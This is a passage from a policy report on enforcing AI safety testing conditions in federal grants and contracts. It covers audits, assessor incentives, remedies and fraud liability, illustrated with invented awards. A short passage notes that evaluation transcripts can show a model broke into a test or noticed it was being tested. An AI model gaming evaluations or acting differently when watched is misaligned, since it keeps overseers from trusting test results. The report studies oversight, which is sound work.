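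Compute records show how many chips the team used and for how long. They are harder to fake because the cloud company or supercomputer centre keeps its own copy. Suppose the team in invented award B reports a training run of 6 million chip-hours, but the cloud company billed the team for 9 million. Failed runs and small experiments may account for the difference, or the team may have trained a second model that it didn't report. For invented award D, the government already has these records because the training takes place on its own machine.

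Test transcripts record everything the model did during an evaluation. They can reveal that a test was broken, that the testers gave the model too little time, or that the model noticed it was being tested. Reading them takes a lot of work. Anthropic missed one of the four break-ins in its own transcripts when it first reviewed them, so an auditor who reads only a small sample can easily miss a rare event.

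The strongest check is to rerun some of the tests. The auditor needs the saved model, the exact questions and tools, and enough computing time. Comparing digital fingerprints of the model files can show that the auditor's copy is the same model the team tested and plans to release. The score will usually differ a little because models' answers are partly random, so the test plan should specify how large a difference needs an explanation.

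Auditors can usually do this work on the recipient's own computers, which avoids extra copies of sensitive material. But they must then trust the recipient to show them the right machine, which is another reason to get compute records from someone else.

### Who could do the checking

CAISI is the obvious candidate to check compliance, since it already tests models from the largest companies. It doesn't seem to have published a headcount or a complete list of its tests, so its budget is the best guide to how much it could take on. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI's predecessor received a single $10 million award from a federal technology fund under the Biden administration.

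The outside evaluation in invented award B costs $400,000. CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for 25 such evaluations and nothing else. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

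CAISI's experience is also mostly with finished models. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, covered models that anyone could download. Checking a grantee's training logs and compute bills is closer to accounting, so CAISI would need to hire people with different skills. It might do better to write the audit methods and recheck a few of the results.

The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could do more of the routine work. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, which keeps the centres independent of AI developers. Under the federation's proposal, the centres would assess models and federal agencies would make the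 final decision, much as agencies do when authorising cloud services.

This arrangement would suit invented award C because these centres can handle classified work. But many depend on the defence department for funding. If the department wants to use the military version of a model, a centre it sponsors may feel pressure to approve it. Using a centre with a different sponsor, or adding a second review by CAISI, would reduce that risk.

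### Assessors paid by those they assess

Under CMMC, the contractor chooses an assessor from an online marketplace and pays the fee, so an assessor known for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB provides some protection against this by authorising assessors, enforcing a code of conduct and hearing appeals. But accreditation bodies have difficulty noticing certificates that were granted too easily, because neither the assessor nor the contractor has a reason to complain.

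The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results of a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

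AI evaluation requires more judgment than measuring smoke from a chimney, which anyone with the right equipment can repeat. Experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous even when they have the same test results. An auditor who wants to please a client can therefore choose the milder of two reasonable interpretations without being dishonest. This makes it more important for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. The same concern applies to the auditors that some frontier labs have agreed to hire.

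For invented award B, the specimen term already lets the agency choose the evaluator. The agency could go further by keeping a short list of qualified evaluators, assigning one at random, and having another repeat a tenth of the tests. An evaluator should not assess a team that it has recently advised. Only a few groups in the country can test a biological model, so the agency may have to accept one that has worked with the team before. In that case, it should at least publish the connection with the results.

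## Penalties for breach and how often they are used

When an audit finds that a recipient skipped a test, the agency can require an extra report, ban the recipient from all federal awards, or impose a penalty in between. The harshest penalties are uncommon and take a long time to impose, and agencies sometimes don't impose the mildest ones.

### From extra reports to debarment

Under the government-wide grant rules in *Remedies for noncompliance*, published in the eCFR (the government's online copy of its regulations), an agency that finds a breach can first add conditions to the award, such as more frequent reports. If it decides that extra conditions can't fix the problem, it can use stronger remedies. The harshest administrative remedy is debarment, which excludes a person or organisation from federal awards for a set period. Cases under the False Claims Act, a fraud law, are separate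 and go through the courts.

| Remedy | Who decides | What they must show | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra conditions | Funding agency | A breach, or a history of breaches | Written reasons, and a way to ask for reconsideration |
| Withheld payment | Funding agency | A breach that extra conditions can't fix | A chance to object, and the money once it fixes the problem |
| Disallowed costs | Funding agency, often after an audit | Spending connected with the breach | A chance to object, and often an appeal |
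| Suspending or ending the award | Funding agency | A breach that extra conditions can't fix | Written notice, a chance to object, and often an appeal |
| Debarment | A separate debarment official | A serious cause, more likely than not | Notice, 30 days to respond, and a written decision |
| False Claims Act liability | A court, unless the parties settle | A knowing, material falsehood, more likely than not | A full lawsuit |

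An agency can suspend an award, which stops one project, or suspend an organisation, which bars it from new awards across the government until an official decides whether to debar it. Suspending an organisation requires only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need to protect the public interest, so an agency can do it before the organisation has had a chance to reply.

Under a purchase contract, the contracting officer usually gives the company at least ten days to fix a problem before ending the contract for default. A poor performance rating can also keep the company from winning later contracts. The agreement for invented award C should list its remedies as well as its disputes procedure.

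For the hypothetical award B, the most useful remedy is probably withholding the next payment. The agency can do this quickly and without going to court, and the recipient can get the payment released by running the missing test.

### How the False Claims Act works

Suppose the team in hypothetical award B skips the retraining test, tells the agency it ran the test, and then requests its next $2 million. That request is a claim for federal money, and the team's statement about the test is false. A recipient can also be liable if it bills for specific work while hiding that it broke an important requirement.

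The government must then show that the recipient knew. Under the Act, knowledge includes deliberately ignoring the truth or recklessly disregarding it, so the government doesn't have to prove an intention to cheat, but an honest mistake isn't enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed at the time. If a company thought it was breaking a vague rule, it can't defend itself later by offering a reasonable interpretation that would have allowed its conduct.

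The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it mattered enough to the government's decision to pay. In the leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a teenager died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic that had billed Medicaid for the work, and her parents learned that most of the staff who treated her lacked the proper licences. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that hiding such a breach can be fraud, but it called the materiality test "demanding" and said that minor breaches don't meet it.

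A recipient found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. The loss is hard to measure when the government has paid for research rather than a product. In 2009 a federal appeals court let the government recover triple the full value of research grants that a company had won with false statements, because the government had received nothing tangible in return. On that reasoning, a court could count the entire $20 million of award B as the loss from a false test report, but it might instead count only the cost of the missing tests.

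Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department then decides whether to take over the case. A whistleblower who sues normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% otherwise. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that whistleblowers can't sue a state this way, which protects many public universities. A separate non-profit that handles a university's federal contracts may not be protected.

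The Act covers requests for money or property. The recipient of hypothetical award D gets only computing time, and its lawyers would probably argue that computing time is neither.

### Why agencies call their terms material

Since *Escobar*, agencies have had a reason to write down which terms they consider important. The U.S. government's July 2026 policy on dangerous biology tells agencies to state in every life-science award that compliance is material to payment, and it cites the False Claims Act's definition of "material". OMB gave a similar instruction for AI purchases. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warned vendors that failing to meet such terms could lead to termination, fraud liability or debarment.

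The label helps the government show that the recipient had fair warning. But the Court said in *Escobar* that a label is relevant but doesn't settle whether a term is material, since otherwise the government could turn every small paperwork rule into grounds for triple damages. Judges also look at the agency's behavior, and regularly paying despite a known breach is strong evidence that the term isn't material. For example, an agency weakens its case if it calls a test report material and then pays six invoices without asking for it.

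### What the cybersecurity cases cost

There don't seem to be any False Claims Act cases over AI safety terms yet. The closest guide is the settlements with universities and defence firms over the defence department's security standard for contractors.

| Recipient | Settled | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing protections on 15 contracts, and misleading dates for fixing them |
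| MORSE Corp | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A reported score of 104, when a consultant later found −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Missing protections and no security plan for a system used on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | A score of 98 for a "fictitious" computer system |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A perfect score of 110, when government auditors found −170 |
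| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | One network that didn't meet the standard from 2020 to 2023 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans between 2018 and 2024 |

Georgia Tech's case concerned a laboratory that did cyber-defence research. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the laboratory ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The university also sent the defence department a security score for the whole campus, although it had no campus-wide computer system to score.

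Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued in July 2022. Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) notes that they cited hundreds of defence contracts, but the government focused on one laboratory. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* counts half of the $875,000 settlement as restitution, so Georgia Tech's research corporation paid double the agreed loss, not triple. The corporation denied the allegations, and it can't charge its legal costs to federal contracts. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) found the sum surprisingly small.

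LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, had assessed itself before the auditors arrived, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the case began with a government audit, not a whistleblower. Insiders started the other six cases. ILC's former director of cybersecurity started the case there and will receive $2.35 million, Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. A former Honeywell employee's share of the settlement is $375,823, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

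An AI programme could benefit from whistleblowers too, because the people who run the tests will know if someone changed the results. But it shouldn't rely on them, because everyone on a small research team may want the model published, and the team may lack the compliance staff that a company with a security department has.

The seven settlements total about $31 million over two years, in a supply chain of about 200,000 companies. There have been other settlements, but a contractor that inflated its score could still reasonably expect to go unpunished.

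Grants carry the same risk as contracts. Georgia Tech and its research corporation also paid $90,000 to settle allegations that they had not supervised their staff closely enough to notice false claims to the National Science Foundation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia.

### EcoHealth Alliance

The government used nearly every administrative remedy against EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, in a dispute over a safety term much like one an AI award might contain. In 2014 NIH's infectious disease institute gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study how bat coronaviruses might spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

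In May 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the work fell under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth thought its engineered viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIH if one grew unexpectedly well. NIH accepted and set the limit at one log, a tenfold increase in growth over the parent strain. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) quotes the resulting award term, which required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with any virus that passed the limit and send the data to NIH and to the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

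NIH then accidentally left the term out of the 2017 award notice. Under the 2018 version, EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately and further research might need review, but EcoHealth no longer had to stop.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment in which a virus had possibly passed the limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment in 2018. NIH's experts thought these were probably two different experiments and asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth didn't have them, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan but never received them. It also said NIH's reporting system had locked it out, but NIH's computer records showed no lockout.

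The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticised both NIH and EcoHealth. The auditors found that EcoHealth had filed a report late and spent $89,171 improperly, out of three awards worth about $8 million. NIH hadn't asked about the missing report for nearly two years, and hadn't explained how soon "immediate notification" was required. It had also ended the grant improperly in April 2020, then reinstated and suspended it that July. The auditors didn't judge whether the virus had passed the limit.

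The penalties grew gradually. In January 2022 NIH added conditions to two of EcoHealth's other awards and demanded a plan to correct the problems. That August it ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant. In September 2023 HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years, after it failed to respond to the charges. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and proposed to debar it. Fox News quotes the HHS official's finding that there was also "adequate evidence" to suspend EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak.

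EcoHealth got more time to answer the charges, sent written arguments, proposed a settlement and met the debarment official. It also dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025. The official decided that the changes had come too late and debarred EcoHealth for five years from its suspension, although the usual maximum is three. The House Oversight Committee announced that HHS had also debarred Daszak.

More than four and a half years passed between the missed deadline and the suspension. If the government had sued for fraud, EcoHealth could have argued that the report wasn't material because NIH didn't follow up on it for two years.

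An AI award should replace "immediately" with a number of hours. It should also give the agency access to partners' records, because HHS found that EcoHealth's agreement with Wuhan lacked the required clause on access. The specimen term for award B has the same gap, since it passes the safety requirements on to partners but doesn't require them to show anyone their logs.

### Martin Cline

NIH can also penalise one scientist without penalising the rest of the institution. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He used recombinant DNA without the approval NIH's rules required, and his university's ethics committee hadn't approved the experiment.

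NIH concluded in 1981 that Cline had broken the rules on both human subjects and recombinant DNA. He lost several grants, and NIH supervised his later work more closely. These penalties were far less disruptive than closing a hospital's research, but Cline, a prominent scientist, still lost a large part of his career. Penalizing an individual works best when one person is clearly responsible. Many people usually work on an AI model, and the person who signs the test report may not be the one who decided to skip a test.

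### Would the penalties deter cheating?

A recipient tempted to skip the tests can compare what it would save with what it would expect to lose:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × size of the penalty

Testing costs $1.2 million in hypothetical award B. In hypothetical award C, it is assumed to cost $6 million because the company has to test both the base model and the military version. Damages in the table are doubled, as in the Georgia Tech settlement. The 15% chance of getting caught comes from the earlier example of auditing a quarter of recipients, and the 60% chance is based on the same reviewers checking everyone.

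| | Invented award B | Invented award C |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by skipping the tests | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Penalty: double the cost of the tests | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| Expected penalty at 15% | $360,000 | $1.8 million |
| Expected penalty at 60% | $1.44 million | $7.2 million |
| Penalty: double the whole award | $40 million | $400 million |
| Expected penalty at 15% | $6 million | $60 million |

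If damages cover only the missing tests, cheating is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. If they cover the whole award, a 3% chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable for award B, and a 1.5% chance is enough for award C. The agency can't control which measure a court will choose, but it can strengthen its case for the larger one by stating in the award that it won't pay for an untested model.

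A team that cheats on testing can also gain by avoiding the six-month wait before release. If that is worth another $3 million to the team in award B, it gains $4.2 million in total by cheating, and a $2.4 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if the team were certain to get caught.

The company in award C would lose more if the department ended the agreement than if it were fined for missing tests. Ending the agreement halfway would deprive the company of up to $100 million in remaining payments. But the department would lose a model that its staff depend on, and it took many months to replace Anthropic's product. A company may therefore doubt that the department would carry out a threat to end the agreement.

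### Harsh penalties and honest reporting

Officials will hesitate to use a penalty that would close a laboratory or remove an important supplier. Agencies have debarred roughly a thousand people and organisations a year across everything the government funds and buys, but a major research university seems very unlikely to be among them, and even the suspension at Johns Hopkins lasted only days.

Harsh penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Under the July 2026 life-science policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years, the same maximum as for deliberately filing a false statement. The agency may also hold the employer in breach. A scientist who realises that she should have reported a result two months earlier therefore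 has a strong reason to say nothing.

Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if the recipient reports the problem within 30 days of learning about it, before it knows of any investigation, and cooperates fully. But Georgia Tech's research corporation paid double after a three-year dispute, so the benefit of reporting early doesn't look very large.

Recipients can ignore mild penalties if nobody follows up. The Washington Times (2023) reports an audit finding that NIH never received 81 of 109 annual audit reports due from foreign grant recipients. Poor follow-up was also the main failure in the case of EcoHealth's late report. A harsher penalty in the award wouldn't have made NIH notice the missing report any sooner.

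Research on crime also suggests that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence for deterrence from the chance of getting caught than from longer prison sentences. Organisations may respond differently, but small and nearly automatic penalties seem the better starting point for AI awards. In award B, the agency could stop payments on the day a test report is late, resume them when it arrives, and take back the money for any test the team didn't run.

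Debarment should remain available for recipients that lie or hide results. For everyone else, the agency could promise not to seek debarment over a breach that they report within two weeks of discovering it. But the agency can't give up the Justice Department's right to sue for fraud, or stop a whistleblower from suing first.

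## Scope creep, paperwork and political use

Strong penalties do more damage when they enforce a bad condition. Critics say a funding condition can spread to work that poses no risk, impose a burden that outweighs its protection, or let officials pursue aims unrelated to safety. A condition can have one of these faults without the others.

### From dangerous pathogens to foreign partners

Federal policy on dual-use research of concern began in 2012 with a short list of pathogens and toxins. The July 2026 policy also bars funding for life-science research abroad that involves listed countries, institutions or people, whatever the organism. It defines life-science research as all study of living things and their products, so the ban applies to surveys of migrating birds as well as anthrax research.

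The screening also creates work for people with no listed partner. Applicants must name their key staff and foreign collaborators, and report any changes during the project. Universities must check all their proposed and current life-science research against the policy and train their researchers every year. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) notes that the policy doesn't specify how thorough that check must be. Baer adds that the foreign screening overlaps with export controls, sanctions and disclosure rules but isn't identical to any of them.

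The government's main reason is that it can't rely on safety oversight in some countries. HHS said in July that taxpayers should never support dangerous experiments or spread other biological risks, at home or abroad. NIH asked for laboratory notebooks from Wuhan under EcoHealth's grant and never got them, which shows why officials worry. The policy still allows other international collaboration if the foreign institution's safety standards are good enough. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards making other countries meet American standards, although he opposed its limits on research at home.

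A similar rule is spreading beyond biology. In July 2026, NSF announced a plan in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* to bar its grantees in every field from working with organisations on federal restricted lists. Senior researchers would not be allowed to hold a post with such an organisation or take its research money during the award. NSF argued that safeguards can't sufficiently reduce the security risk these organisations pose, and that matching the defence department's approach would make the rules more consistent and reduce paperwork.

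These are serious reasons, but they concern who does the research, not how dangerous it is. Keeping a partner rule separate from a safety rule would be better, because officials could then review or repeal one without the other. If an AI testing term also restricted foreign partners, it could stop the team in invented award A from writing a paper with a colleague abroad, even though the team trains no model.

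Oversight can also shrink. NIH describes its draft biosafety policy as covering all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research". Under the draft, NIH's rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants, some of which now need a committee's approval. Universities would themselves handle minor accidents, such as a bite from a low-risk laboratory animal.

### How much time researchers spend on paperwork

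The most widely quoted figures come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to simplify research administration. In early 2012 it surveyed lead researchers who had held federal grants or contracts in the previous academic year. It received 13,453 responses from 99 institutions, a response rate of 26%. On average, respondents estimated that 42% of their time on federally funded research went to meeting requirements rather than doing the research.

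The result was the same as in a survey from the mid-2000s. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that it rose to 44.3% in 2018, or about 12 hours a week. *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* (Licitra) reports that more than 11,000 researchers took part in the latest survey.

The 44% of research time includes writing grant proposals, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Simplify Research Regulations*. Scientists would have to do that under almost any system of competitive grants, so not all of this time is lost to regulation. The numbers are also researchers' own estimates, and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been more likely to respond. Some of the problem is a lack of support staff. Respondents to the 2012 survey thought adequate help would save them about four hours a week, according to Chemistry World's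 *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing*.

Still, safety and ethics rules can take a lot of time where they apply. Buck, writing for the Good Science Project, reports that ethics review was by far the most time-consuming requirement for researchers who worked with people or animals. Masucci also lists larger budgets and funding from several agencies among the factors that increased the workload.

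There doesn't seem to be a newer survey of researchers' time, but there are newer estimates of institutions' spending. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) cites a 2022 survey on NIH's data-sharing policy. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research money expected to spend nearly $1.4 million a year complying, and smaller ones just over $1 million. A university with a tenth of the research money of a larger one could therefore pay more than 70% as much to comply.

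Universities may not recover what they spend on compliance. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* explains that the government has capped the reimbursement rate for their administrative costs at 26% since 1991. A university already at the limit has to pay for another compliance officer itself.

Nobody measured the accidents that safety rules prevented, so none of these figures shows that the rules' burdens outweigh their benefits. The National Academies make a narrower argument that is easier to accept. When rules aren't matched to risk, researchers spend time on safety precautions for harmless projects that they could have spent on precautions for dangerous ones.

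### The CHIPS Act subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build semiconductor factories in the United States. Congress set some of the conditions. Companies had to pay construction workers locally prevailing wages, for example, and couldn't greatly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

The Commerce Department added more requirements in February 2023. A company seeking over $150 million had to submit a plan for affordable child care for its factory and construction workers, and to share some of its profits if they greatly exceeded its forecasts. The department also gave preference to companies that promised not to buy back their own shares, and encouraged agreements with construction unions.

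The columnist Ezra Klein called this approach "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that the government had added so many worthy goals to one programme that it might fail at the main one. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the child care requirement as a practical way to find enough workers. She had a point, but the same argument could justify requiring a housing or transport plan.

The programme was slow. Commerce announced its first preliminary award in December 2023, 16 months after the Act became law, and signed most of the large final agreements between November 2024 and January 2025. But the department also had to hire a team, examine companies' finances and negotiate payment milestones. Some projects faced environmental review under an older law, until Congress exempted many of them in October 2024.

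Some of the best-known factory delays had other causes. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, blamed a shortage of skilled workers when it postponed its first Arizona plant in July 2023, before Commerce had made any awards. Intel delayed its Ohio project as its finances weakened. The extra conditions must have lengthened applications and negotiations, but there is no good evidence that they caused most of the delay. By January 2025, Commerce had committed more than $30 billion in final awards.

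An agency writing AI terms should still take the criticism seriously. A plan for testing a biological model helps an award produce a model that people can safely use. A child care plan may also be worthwhile, but adding it to the same term would give applicants another reason to resist the testing.

### A tool for any administration

In August 2025 the next administration converted Intel's unpaid CHIPS grants into shares, which gave the government about 10% of the company, and dropped the profit-sharing terms on the money the government had already paid. A funding condition may not survive a change of president, and a new administration can use the money as leverage for other goals.

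Funding conditions can change with the party in power, as has happened repeatedly in foreign aid. In 1984 President Reagan barred foreign groups that performed or promoted abortion from receiving family-planning aid. President Clinton dropped the rule in 1993. Since then, every Republican president has restored it and every Democratic successor has dropped it.

For AI, the clearest example is the requirement that language models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. Supporters reasonably argue that a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence needs accurate answers, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a product that favours one party. They often cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers.

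*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) supports the aim but finds the enforcement weak and uneven. Vendors largely assess themselves, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told senators that vendors of untruthful models faced "pretty harsh" repercussions. But Hickok writes that the government kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok model after civil society groups sent officials examples of it repeating conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial. She isn't a neutral observer, because her own organisation was one of those groups.

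A neutrality requirement is open to political use because officials decide what counts as neutral. The July 2025 order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A later administration could keep the demand for accuracy and use it against models that question its views on climate or vaccines. A requirement to run a named test and report the score gives officials less room to impose their own views.

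President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 uses federal money to influence state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous. States with such laws would lose access to some leftover money from a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. He also told agencies to consider giving other discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce it during the grant.

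Supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that one large state could set policy for the whole country. Critics answer that Congress should make that decision. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation. Critics also point out that no comprehensive federal law exists to replace the state laws, which include safety rules for the largest models.

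The order doesn't withdraw any money until an agency puts the condition into a particular programme. A state could then argue in court that the agency lacks authority or that AI laws have too little to do with broadband. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws, as the order required. By early December, it wasn't clear that any state had lost a grant because of its AI law.

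Scientists also worry about political control of individual awards. In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to block OMB's proposed grant rule, which they fear would expose NIH grants to political interference (AIBS, 2026). The people who would run an AI safety programme may support testing but hesitate to give political appointees another reason to stop a grant.

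### Keeping a term small

A drafter can limit all three problems, but no single safeguard is enough. Invented award A, the $600,000 interpretability grant, is a good test because a safety term should place almost no burden on that team.

If a term has an expiry date, the agency must justify it again after, say, three years. The date must end the recipient's duties as well as the agency's policy, or the team in award A could still be filing statements under a rule that no longer exists. But useful measures can expire through neglect. Congress created a Research Policy Board in 2016 to reduce duplication in research rules, and the board's legal authority expired in September 2021 before OMB had appointed anyone to it.

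Scheduled reviews have a poor record. Buck finds that reports on research paperwork since 1999 rarely made a specific person responsible for fixing the problem by a set date. An AI term should name the official who must review it every year. For projects like award A, that official should count the hours teams spent and the useful notices they sent. If 1,000 small awards produced no useful notice in two years, the agency should drop the duty for them. Tying the review to the expiry date helps because the term then ends if nobody does the review.

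The simplest way to protect award A is a size floor, such as an exemption for every award under $1 million. But applicants might split a large project into smaller ones, and a cheap project can still produce a dangerous finding. A better option is a risk floor, which would apply the main duties only to teams that train a covered model. Award A's team would have to give notice only if it found a new way to remove a model's safeguards.

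A common standard across agencies would let a research team use the same form for NSF and the Department of Energy. Agencies won't easily agree on one because, as Issues in Science and Technology explains, they are rewarded for carrying out their own missions, not for coordinating with each other. Common rules can also spread a bad requirement faster, and NSF's plan for foreign partners shows how consistency can become a reason to extend a restriction. The standard should therefore limit how much agencies can require, and an agency that wants to add more should have to explain why in public.

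The agency could also cap compliance costs. A cap of 0.5% of the award would limit award A's costs to $3,000, and the agency would have to pay for any further compliance work or waive it. The cap must count university staff time as well as researchers' time, because the university may not be able to recover the cost of its staff's time. Projects that train covered models need a much higher cap, because testing alone takes 6% of the hypothetical award B.

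A published list of exclusions may help most in day-to-day work, because a researcher can check it in minutes. It could exclude theoretical work and the study of existing models without further training, which would exempt most of award A. It should also state that the term doesn't regulate a model's political opinions or the recipient's hiring or choice of partners. A future administration could rewrite the list, so only a statute would give lasting protection against political use.

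With these safeguards, and assuming that award A lasts three years, its duties might look like this:

| Duty | Hours over three years |
|---|---|
| Read the term and the exclusions | 2 |
| Sign a one-page statement each year | 3 |
| Give notice of one risky finding, if there is one | 6 |
| **Total** | **11** |

At $100 an hour, 11 hours cost $1,100, or just under 0.2% of the award.

### Would such a narrow term be useless?

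By design, the term would have little effect on most projects like award A. If an agency funded 1,000 such projects, spending 6% of each award on testing would cost $36 million, enough for 90 outside evaluations like the one in award B. The narrow term would cost at most $1.1 million, and the agency could spend the difference on the few projects that train a dangerous model.

The objection is stronger for dangers that nobody has thought of. The old list of 15 pathogens and toxins left out coronaviruses, and an AI term with a list of exclusions could miss a danger in the same way. The drafter can reduce this risk by treating the list as a presumption. A team that sees a serious danger in excluded work should have to notify the agency, but it shouldn't be penalized for an honest misjudgement. Some teams will still miss the danger, and a broader term would catch a few of those cases. But officials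 would also receive thousands of reports about harmless work, and they might overlook one about a serious danger.

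## Whether the terms would reach frontier labs

Frontier labs can turn down federal money if they dislike the terms. Their decision would depend on what they would lose by refusing, which varies a lot between a research award, a defence contract and a lease on federal land.

### What a lab would lose by refusing

The federal budget request for fiscal 2025 included roughly $3 billion for civilian AI research across all agencies. The defence department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. The civilian AI research request is less than 2% of that.

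Anthropic's figures are the most useful for comparison because court records also show what the company stood to lose from federal action. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reports that its sales were running at more than $19 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

| What the lab gives up | Value a year | Share of $19 billion |
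|---|---|---|
| The largest second-phase Genesis Mission award ($15 million over three years) | $5 million | 0.03% |
| The defence agreement, if the department used all of it | $100 million | 0.5% |
| All the business at risk from the government's 2026 measures against Anthropic | "Multiple billions" | More than 10% |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and takes "multiple" to mean at least two. Anthropic has grown since March, so the first two shares are probably smaller now. Those shares are smaller still for Google, because its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025.

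Testing under hypothetical award C would cost an assumed $6 million, or 3% of the $200 million award. A company that cared only about money would accept that cost to keep the award, but it would probably refuse a condition that delayed its commercial models. Suppose a company has $19 billion in annual sales and a new model would raise them by 10%, or about $160 million a month. Delaying two such models by a month each would cost it about $320 million in sales, more than the whole award.

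### Research awards

Frontier labs barely depend on federal research awards. They train their models with money from investors and customers, and only 19 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects went to companies of any kind. Anthropic is itself committing $150 million to the Genesis Mission over three years, or $50 million a year, ten times the yearly value of the largest second-phase award.

An award term could still affect a lab that works with a federally funded university. For example, if the lab lent an unreleased model to the team in invented award A, the agency could require the team to keep the model secure and report any new way of removing its safeguards. The agency couldn't easily make the lab test its other models, because the lab could withdraw the model it lent, which would hurt the university more than the lab.

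Federal grants also pay to train many of the researchers whom the labs later hire. Someone who ran careful tests as a student may keep doing so at a company, but that influence is slow and hard to measure.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Purchase contracts give the government more leverage, and the dispute between the defence department and Anthropic is the best evidence of how much. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the department still granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

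According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. But the department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and thought the restrictions gave a supplier a veto over military operations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

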